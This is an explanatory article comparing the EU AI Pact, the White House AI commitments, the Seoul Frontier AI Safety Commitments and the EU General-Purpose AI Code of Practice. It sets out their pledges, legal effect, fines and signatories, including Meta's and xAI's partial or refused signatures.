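# The EU AI Pact compared with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and other voluntary AI commitments

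## What each instrument asks companies to promise

The EU AI Pact is a voluntary scheme through which companies prepare for the EU's AI Act before they have to comply with it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs it, and companies have been able to sign its pledges since September 2024. Three other instruments are also voluntary: the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that the UK and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025.

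All four instruments are voluntary, but they involve different kinds of promises. Pact signatories make promises about their own organizations, such as finding out what AI they build or use and training the people who work with it. Signatories of the other three mostly make promises about models, the large trained programs that many AI products run on.

### The AI Act and its terms

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's binding law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Both EU instruments use its terms. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private purposes. One firm can be both. A high-risk AI system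 is one whose use, for example in hiring or credit assessment, makes it subject to strict rules under the Act.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable of these models, such as harm to public health, security or fundamental rights that can spread from one model to everything built on it.

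Two thresholds are measured in floating-point operations, the elementary steps of arithmetic that a computer performs while training a model. The lower one, 10²³, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more operations than that and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, though there are exceptions in both directions. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers typically use about this much computing power to train a model with one billion parameters.

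Providers of models that pose systemic risk have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the higher threshold, matches the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model should not be classified this way. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

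### The Pact

The European Commission describes the Pact as having two pillars. Pillar I is a network, open to companies, non-profit organisations, academics and civil servants, who exchange experience and can attend webinars. All the pledges are in Pillar II. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that runs the Pact, drafted them and revised them after comments from the network.

The text that the EU AI Office (2024) produced fills three pages. Every signatory takes on three core pledges:

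- to adopt an AI governance strategy, which should both foster the use of AI in the organisation and work towards compliance with the Act;
- to map the AI systems that it provides or deploys in areas the Act would treat as high-risk;
- to promote AI literacy among its staff and others who handle AI systems on its behalf.

The first of these is partly a promise to use more AI, which is unusual in a document about risk. The third follows Article 4 of the Act almost phrase by phrase. That article now requires providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy but does not require them to guarantee any particular level of it, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

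Signatories also agree only to "make best efforts to meet or contribute to" the core pledges, and to do the mapping as far as feasible. A company that tried in earnest but finished only half the mapping has arguably kept its word. The European Commission's announcement of the first signatories, *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), omits these qualifiers. It describes the second pledge as a commitment to identify likely high-risk systems, and adds to the third a phrase about ensuring ethical and responsible AI development that is not in the pledge text.

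Beyond the core there are seventeen optional pledges, again on a best-efforts basis, in two lists. Ten are for organisations that develop AI systems. These can promise:

- processes to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and policies to mitigate them;
- policies on the quality of training and test data;
- logging, so that someone can later trace what a system did;
- information for deployers on proper use and limitations;
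- measures for human oversight of high-risk systems;
- systems that tell people they are dealing with an AI;
- detectable marks, such as watermarks, in AI-generated content, and the means for deployers to label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest.

The other seven are for deployers, who can promise:

- a map of the risks to the fundamental rights of the people their systems affect;
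- measures for human oversight of high-risk systems;
- visible labels on deepfakes, and on AI-written text about public matters unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility;
- notice to people who are dealing with an AI;
- an explanation to people when an AI system has helped to make a decision that harms their health, safety or fundamental rights;
- notice to workers and their representatives about AI in the workplace.

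The developer and deployer lists include human oversight in the same words, but only developers pledge risk mitigation. For labelling, the developer builds in the mark and the deployer shows the label. The European Commission (2026) has since published a separate voluntary code on AI-generated content, and SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* describes the same division in that code.

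Companies have signed up to both lists. One year into the Pact, the European Commission counted 63% of signatories as both providers and deployers, 18% as deployers only and 14% as providers only. The deployer-only companies put no AI system of their own on the market, so they could not have signed an instrument for model developers.

A footnote in the pledge text excludes the requirements on general-purpose models from organisations' Pact commitments and leaves those requirements to the codes of practice.

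### From the White House to Seoul

The first of the model commitments came from Washington. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven AI companies had agreed to a common text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple in 2024. The text contains eight commitments:

1. to have insiders and outside experts attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, self-replication and bias;
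2. to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against intruders and insiders;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. to develop watermarks or similar means by which users can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. to publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of significant new models;
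7. to give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and privacy;
8. to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

It is hard to see how a company could fail the last two. The others are firmer, but they don't specify how much testing or protection is enough. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no criteria in the commitments for deciding whether a company had kept them, so they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own.

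The scope clause changed between the July and September rounds. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If the frontier moves as the industry advances, a company behind the leaders could keep releasing models that the commitments never cover. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers any model more powerful than the most advanced one the same company has produced. This suited the second group of signatories, several of which were not competing to build the largest model. The two wordings have much the same effect for a company already at the frontier, and neither covers a model smaller and weaker than the company's flagship.

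The September text is softer in other places. Companies need to attend to the listed dangers only where they are relevant to a model's capabilities and use, and they share information only in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts. Wang and colleagues treat the new scope as a change to the commitments as a whole, though no clause in the September text applies it to the first seven companies.

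Ten months after the first round, the Seoul commitments took over this list nearly item by item. In the text that an archive of AI policy documents preserves as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories reaffirm all eight White House themes as current best practice. Then they go further. Each company promises to publish a safety framework, a document on how it will handle severe risks from its models, before the next AI summit, in France. In it the company is to:

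- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
- explain how it will keep risks below them;
- lay down what it will do if a model reaches one.

In the last step of that procedure, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds. This is the strongest promise in any of the voluntary texts before the Code. The White House commitments have no equivalent, so a company could test a model, find it dangerous, report the finding and still release it without breaking any of the eight commitments.

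Each company sets its own thresholds under the Seoul promise, and their level determines how much the promise restrains it. The company should take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. An outsider should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company could still set its thresholds so high that it never expects to reach them. Companies may also change their approach later if they publicly explain why.

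The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The AI Act defines the capabilities behind systemic risk in almost the same terms.

### The Code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission had written the Pact pledges itself. The Code is meant to give model providers a way to show that they meet the Act.

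The Code has three chapters. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Under the first two chapters, a provider documents its model on a standard form and draws up a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

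That third chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is by far the most detailed of the texts compared here, with ten commitments over more than 35 pages. In its core process, a provider first writes a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. Before it puts a model on the market, it identifies the risks, analyses them and judges whether they are acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only once it has judged the risks acceptable.

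This is the Seoul stopping rule in more procedural form, and it shares the same weak point, since the provider still writes its own criteria. But the provider has less room. Four risks are compulsory in every assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The provider must also justify its judgement to the AI Office, in a model report due by the time the model reaches the market. The report covers:

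- why the provider considers the risks acceptable, and under what conditions that reasoning would fail;
- the results of the tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one;
- any available reports by the outside evaluators who took part.

For its most capable models a provider updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The duty to report serious incidents has no parallel in the other three instruments. Deadlines for the first report run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. They are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights law. A final report is due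 within 60 days after the provider resolves the incident.

Signatories of the Code promise less public disclosure than signatories of the Seoul commitments, who publish their frameworks. Code signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, but publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| Instrument | Date and sponsor | Who may sign | Object | Main promises |
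|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pact | September 2024; European Commission | Companies of any size that provide or deploy AI systems | Organisations and their uses of AI | Governance strategy, map of likely high-risk systems, staff AI literacy; optional pledges on oversight, risk and labelling |
| White House commitments | July 2023; US government | AI companies that the administration brought together | Mostly new generative models above a set level of power | Red-teaming, protection of weights, watermarks, public reports |
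| Seoul commitments | May 2024; UK and South Korea | Developers of frontier AI | Frontier models and systems | Published safety framework with thresholds; no development or deployment if risks stay above them |
| The Code | July 2025; European Commission, with independent drafters | Providers of general-purpose models | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk | Documentation and copyright policy; safety framework, model report and incident reports for systemic-risk models |

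### A bank and a laboratory

Suppose a bank in the EU buys software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. The bank is a deployer because it uses the software under its own authority. The European Commission's *Employment* page classes systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, and a note by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard on the Commission's draft guidelines specifically lists CV screening.

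If a bank that uses software to rank job applicants signs the Pact, its map of high-risk systems should include that software, and its literacy pledge covers the recruiters who read the rankings. The bank can also pledge human oversight and a study of the risks to applicants' rights, both from the deployers' list. The software's vendor can also sign and make the developers' pledges on data, logging and instructions for use.

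None of the other three instruments applies to the bank, even if the vendor built its tool on a large language model. In that case, the Code may help the bank indirectly, because the model's provider documents the model's capabilities and limits for companies like the vendor, but the bank has nothing to sign. Adapting a model would rarely change this. Under the Commission's FAQ, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as a model provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

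Suppose a laboratory trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more powerful than any model it or its rivals have released, and sells access to it in the EU. The figure is 300 times the lower threshold and three times the higher one, so all three chapters of the Code are relevant. If the laboratory has also signed the White House and Seoul commitments, it has promised the White House to red-team the model and protect its weights, and promised at Seoul to publish a framework with a stopping rule. Its next model might be cheaper and weaker, trained with 10²⁴ operations. Unless the Commission designates that model as posing systemic risk, only the Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to it. The model falls outside either wording of the White House scope clause, and would hardly count as frontier AI under the Seoul definition.

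An AI laboratory can also sign the Pact as an employer and a seller of products. Its pledges might cover the software it uses to hire people, the training of its staff, and a notice telling chatbot users that they are talking to a machine. They could also cover watermarks on generated images, which the White House commitments cover too. But a laboratory that signed only the Pact would make no specific promise to test whether its new model could help someone develop biological weapons, or to protect the model's weights from theft.

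## What a signature changes in law

Signing the Pact places no legal duty on a company. The European Commission calls the pledges "declarations of engagement" and says they are not legally binding. Each declaration describes actions that the company plans or has begun, with a timeline. A company that misses its own deadlines is liable under the AI Act only if the same lapse breaks one of the Act's rules, and a company that never signed would be equally liable for that lapse.

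The White House and Seoul commitments have no more legal force than the Pact. Neither text includes a penalty or gives anyone the job of enforcing it. The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Ordinary law still applies to all three, so a company that advertised a promise while secretly breaking it might face a claim for misleading consumers or investors, but its liability would come from the false statement.

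EU law has a procedure for making a company's promises binding, but signing the Pact does not involve it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, created this procedure for certain AI systems, such as those that a model's developer builds on its own model. Under the new Article 75b, a company under investigation can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding by a formal decision. A company that then breaks them risks a fine, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

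### How the Code takes effect

The Code is voluntary too, and the European Commission says it "does not impose obligations". The obligations come from Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, which have applied since 2 August 2025 whether or not a provider signs anything.

Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (European Commission, *Article 53*). Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*).

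To sign the Code, someone with authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive, completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. There is no deadline for signing, and according to the European Commission a signatory may withdraw at any time. If the Code changes, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign the new version.

The Code had to pass an official assessment before a signature could have legal effect. Article 56 required the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, to assess whether the Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission gave its favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, one day before those duties began to apply. Digital Policy Alert notes in its summary of the opinion that the Board was to issue a separate assessment, and the European Commission now lists both bodies as having confirmed the Code. Under the ninth paragraph of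 the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, the Commission could have written common rules itself if the AI Office had found the Code inadequate, so developers who disliked parts of the draft had some reason to help finish it.

Since that assessment, providers "may rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance. The Commission focuses on whether a signatory follows the Code, so the signatory doesn't have to justify a method of its own. The signatory must still carry out the measures, because signing a chapter, such as the one on copyright, doesn't demonstrate compliance if the provider then ignores it.

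A provider that does not sign must show that it meets the same duties by "alternative adequate means". It reports its measures to the AI Office and explains why they are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The European Commission's reason is that the AI Office knows less about how they comply. That reason is sound, but the extra work for non-signatories also adds to the pressure to sign.

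Providers can also sign the chapters separately. Article 56 expressly allows a provider without a systemic-risk model to commit only to the parts of the Code that cover Article 53 duties, which in practice are the Transparency and Copyright chapters. It has no matching clause for signing only the Safety and Security chapter, but the Commission accepted xAI's signature to that chapter alone. A provider that leaves out a chapter has to prove compliance with the duties in that chapter without relying on the Code.

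### No presumption of conformity

The AI Act presumes that a company following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request, meets the law unless someone shows the contrary. Signatories of the Code do not get this presumption of conformity, though they are commonly said to. The mistake is easy to make because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) each deal with codes in one sentence and harmonised standards in the next, and only the second sentence contains the presumption.

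A provider that follows the Code's Copyright chapter in every detail has good evidence, probably the best available, that its copyright policy meets Article 53, but the Commission may still find that evidence insufficient. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard instead, it would be presumed to comply, and the Commission would have to rebut that presumption.

The lawmakers have since confirmed this reading. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's text describes the legal effect of the codes as limited and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and creates no rule of its own, but here it agrees with the wording of the articles. (It cites Article 54(2) where it apparently means 55(2).)

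The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes formally because, according to the same recital, codes with such limited effect do not need formal approval. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into effect, and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act never defined that status. On one reading, a code with general validity would have become the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, for signatories and everyone else, which would have left it hardly voluntary. The Commission never used the power on the Code. The Future of Life Institute's online page on Article 56 prints the repealed paragraph directly after its replacement, with nothing to separate them, so readers could mistake it for current law.

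After the change, Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although Article 56 no longer contains an approval procedure. Recital 41 favours signatories, because it states that providers should be able to rely on codes that have passed the adequacy assessment. Before the Omnibus, it could be argued that the assessment of August 2025 was not an approval, since the Act used the word "approve" for the implementing act.

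### Three providers and the same maximum fine

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *Article 101* of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is the limit for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it. Article 101 makes no exception for small companies.

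Three hypothetical providers, each with a turnover of €2 billion, each put a new model with systemic risk on the EU market in October 2026. The first has signed the whole Code. The second, like xAI, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The third, like Meta, has signed no part of the Code.

| | Whole Code | Safety and Security only | No signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 |
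| Evidence on documentation and copyright | Adherence to the Code | Other adequate means | Other adequate means |
| Evidence on systemic risk | Adherence to the Code | Adherence to the Code | Other adequate means |
| Maximum fine | €60 million | €60 million | €60 million |

Suppose that all three neglect their security and thieves copy the models' weights. Each may have infringed Article 55. The Commission would compare the precautions of the first two with the security measures in the Code. The third would have to explain why it had thought its precautions adequate.

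The fines could differ, although the ceiling is the same. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets the amount, but doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. The Commission's guidelines treat adherence as a possible mitigating factor, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). No text guarantees a reduction of any size, and a signatory that had ignored the security measures would have a weak case for one. If the failure concerned copyright instead, the second provider would have no commitment under the Code to cite.

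Article 101 also lists what the Commission can punish: infringements of the Act, failure to properly answer requests for information, failure to carry out measures it has requested, and refusal of access to a model. Breaching the Code is not on the list. A signatory that departs from the Code but meets the Act another way has therefore committed no offence, though it must then show that it complies with the Act, much as a non-signatory would.

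From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Office also undertook to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and not to fault them for violating the Act. The Commission could not yet fine anybody during that period, which limited the benefit of this promise.

A provider that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and cannot be fined for that model before then. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) found it unclear whether enforcement begins in 2026 or 2027 for a modified version released after August 2025 but built on a model from before that date. It also warned that private parties may sue over non-compliance before the Commission can impose fines.

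### Binding rules overtake the Pact

Some of the Pact's pledges anticipated duties that have since become binding.

AI literacy came first, when Article 4 became binding on 2 February 2025, little more than four months after the first companies had signed the Pact. The article originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff, so for nearly eighteen months the law required more than the Pact's pledge to promote literacy. The Omnibus then reduced this requirement to the present duty to support literacy because, according to the European Parliament and Council, a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones. The law now requires roughly what the pledge does, but it binds every provider and deployer, including those that never signed the Pact.

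Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required notice to people who are dealing with an AI system, marks on AI-generated content and labels on deepfakes. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, has urged its members to check without delay whether the article covers their systems. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Where Article 50 applies, a Pact signatory's promise of best efforts on watermarks or deepfake labels is no longer enough.

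The separate code of practice on AI-generated content supports these duties, just as the General-Purpose AI Code supports Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission distinguishes the two codes by audience. The General-Purpose AI Code covers documentation for authorities and for companies that build on a model, while the content code covers marks and labels for people who see or hear the output. A company that trains an image model and also sells an image generator could use both.

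After the Omnibus, the Commission assesses whether following the content code is adequate to meet the duties to mark and label content. If it finds the code inadequate, it may adopt common rules. Recital 41 also covers this code, so following the code gives no presumption of conformity either.

The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The lawmakers blamed late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

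The delay extends the Pact, because companies can sign it until the Act fully applies. A bank that signed in September 2024 and mapped its high-risk systems was preparing for rules due in less than two years. The rules for its recruitment software are now due more than three years after it signed. During the extra sixteen months, any pledges the bank made on human oversight have no equivalent in force among the Act's high-risk rules.

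Some systems may stay outside those rules for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. Under recital 39, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the rules began. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. But a vendor could launch a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. For such a tool, a pledge under the Pact to keep logs or provide for human oversight could remain the only commitment of its kind, and nobody could enforce it.

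### Safety frameworks become law in two American states

The central Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, has become a legal duty in the United States, but only at state level. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. For a Seoul signatory below either figure, the promise remains voluntary.

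Unlike the Seoul text, SB 53 sets a penalty for a company that breaks its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of this size and far below the €60 million ceiling in the example above. The company still writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version with a justification. SB 53 also contains no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop if risks stay above the thresholds.

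New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

It is unclear whether these laws trigger the expiry condition in the White House commitments, because the text does not specify whose regulations count and nobody is appointed to decide. A signatory could argue that California's law has already ended its promise to publish reports on new models. Another could reply that only a federal rule can replace the promise, because it was made to the federal government.

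## Who signed which commitments, and who refused

Six companies have signed all four instruments: Amazon, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most companies on the Pact's list have signed none of the other three, and several of the best-known AI developers have never signed the Pact.

The table groups companies by what they signed. It uses the European Commission's list for the Pact as of July 2026 and its list for the Code from September 2026. The White House list has had 16 names since Apple joined in 2024. The Seoul list began with 16 names and reached 20 on 7 February 2025, when Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai joined (MLex, 2025).

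| Companies | Pact (July 2026) | White House (2024) | Seoul (February 2025) | Code (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | One chapter |
| Inflection AI, Meta, Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Samsung | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce | Yes | Yes | No | No |
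| Aleph Alpha, Fastweb, Open Hippo | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Apple, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | Yes | No | No |
| 01.ai, G42, Magic AI, MiniMax, Naver, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, LINAGORA, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer | No | No | No | Yes |
| More than 215 others | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **More than 230** | **16** | **20** | **21, plus xAI** |

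Some entries on the Pact's list name only part of a company. Amazon's entry is for Amazon Europe Core, one of its subsidiaries, and Honor, a Chinese phone maker, is listed as Honor Technologies France. Two PwC companies have separate entries. The pledges concern an organisation's own practices, so an outsider can't tell from the list whether Amazon's pledges cover the rest of the group. According to the Commission, over half of the signatories have added optional pledges to the three core ones, but the list gives only names and doesn't show which signatories did so.

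### Why so few companies signed both EU instruments

According to Stieffatre's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*, the Pact had 115 signatories when the Commission presented them on 25 September 2024. The number has since doubled. The signatories include Porsche, Scania, Allianz, Intesa Sanpaolo, Mastercard, Vodafone and Brittany Ferries.

Few of these companies have any reason to sign the Code. According to the European Commission's FAQ, it is open to providers of general-purpose models and to companies that may become providers. A ferry operator whose chatbot runs on another company's model has no reason to sign, and neither does the bank with its recruitment software.

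Nine of the Code's 21 signatories also signed the Pact. They are the six companies that signed everything, plus the German developer Aleph Alpha, the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, and Open Hippo. These nine make up less than 4% of the Pact's signatories. The Pact's lack of legal effect may partly explain why the other twelve Code signatories did not sign it.

Some companies' absence from the Code is harder to explain. Samsung signed the Pact and the Seoul commitments, which were for developers of frontier AI, but it is not on the Code's list of signatories. Adobe and Salesforce signed the Pact and made promises to the White House about generative models, but they did not sign the Code either.

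The 21 names on the Code's list also include companies without systemic-risk models. A provider that has no such model and doesn't plan one may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, but the Commission then expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover.

### Eight names disappear from the Code

The European Commission's list of signatories to the Code had 26 names on 4 August 2025, according to a copy of the page from that day. It had 28 by April 2026 and 21 by 1 August 2026.

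Eight of the original 26 signatories are no longer on the Commission's list: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA and Virtuo Turing. Three companies have been added: AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA. The list also included re-inventa in April but not in August.

The Commission gives no reason for the removals on its page, and none of the companies is known to have explained them publicly. Some companies may have left by choice. The AI Office may also have removed companies that turned out neither to provide a general-purpose model nor to plan one. Most of the names were removed in the months before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. But fear of fines would be a poor reason to withdraw, since leaving the Code does not reduce a provider's exposure to them.

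The departures considerably reduced the number of signatories but hardly changed the Code's coverage of the most capable models, because none of the large developers left.

### Meta's two refusals

Meta declined to join the Pact on 24 September 2024, the day before the Commission presented the first signatories. A spokesperson said the company was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time" and could join later, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Spurns EU’s Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law* (2024). The spokesperson also welcomed harmonised EU rules in the version of the statement in NDTV's *Meta Will Not Immediately Join EU's AI Pact Ahead Of New Law*. Meta was still not on the list of signatories 22 months later.

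Bloomberg suggested a further reason, which Meta did not give. Other people can adapt Meta's Llama models with little control from Meta, which could make the risks harder to map. The pledge text gives this theory only limited support, because a company maps only the high-risk systems that it provides or deploys itself, so systems that others build with Llama would mostly fall outside Meta's mapping.

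The Commission responded mildly. *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission’s AI Pact* (Bustamante, 2024) quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying, "These are private companies and they are entitled to make their own decisions." Regnier urged all companies to sign and expected more to do so over time.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, and said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also sided with European companies that had criticised the rules, warning that such over-reach would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European businesses that want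 to build on them.

The passages Kroet quotes don't identify any measure that goes too far, so the charge is hard to test. The official assessment two weeks later didn't settle the question either, because a code can cover all the relevant duties and still include measures that go beyond them.

Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty has some merit, since following the Code gives no presumption of conformity. But Meta has not gained certainty by refusing, because it must now defend its own methods of compliance.

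This time the Commission replied with a warning. Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice* reports that Regnier told Bloomberg that providers that don't sign "will have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny". A spokesperson told Politico the Code was voluntary "but a solid benchmark", according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. The Commission had no such leverage over companies that stayed out of the Pact.

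Meta has not reversed either decision. However, according to the European Commission, by the end of July 2026 it had signed a separate code under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Meta signed the section for providers, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Meta has been more willing to sign in Washington. On 29 September 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the reports of both, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

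Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord, which has no legal force, with EU fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The contrast is correct, but it compares a pledge with a law. The accord's closer European equivalent is the AI Pact, which is also voluntary.

### Partial and reluctant signatures

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's* (31 July 2025) reported the company's reasons, which it gave in a post on X. xAI wrote that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were clearly an over-reach. It did not specifically object to the Transparency chapter in the post.

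xAI thus accepted by far the longest chapter and refused the two short ones. This is less surprising given that it had already promised a safety framework when it signed the commitments at Seoul. Its copyright objection is harder to assess. According to Engadget, the Code's copyright rules include a ban on training with pirated material and a duty to respect requests from writers and artists to leave their work out. But the Act itself requires every provider to have a policy for respecting such requests where they are valid under EU copyright law.

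Google signed the whole Code despite reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, posted on 30 July 2025, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the final text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early version had. He remained concerned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe’s development and deployment of AI". He put the possible gain from AI at €1.4 trillion a year by 2034, or 8% of Europe's economy, and stressed that Europe needed to deploy the tools quickly.

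Google's worry about slower deployment is close to Kaplan's warning of twelve days earlier. Google signed anyway, so the worry alone can't explain Meta's refusal. Google's signature also doesn't mean that it agreed with the rules, which would bind it whether or not it signed.

A company can sign the Pact and still oppose the AI Act's timetable. Airbus signed the Pact, and according to The Brussels Times, it was also one of the companies that asked the EU to delay the Act by two years. Preparing early for a law is compatible with wanting more time before it applies.

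### Absences that nobody has explained

The evidence that large companies refused to sign the Pact varies by company, although press reports in September 2024 often treated every absence as a refusal. Meta gave a reason for not signing. A spokesperson for Mistral, the French developer, told Bloomberg that it would not sign, but the report includes no reason. There is no known public explanation for Apple's or Anthropic's absence.

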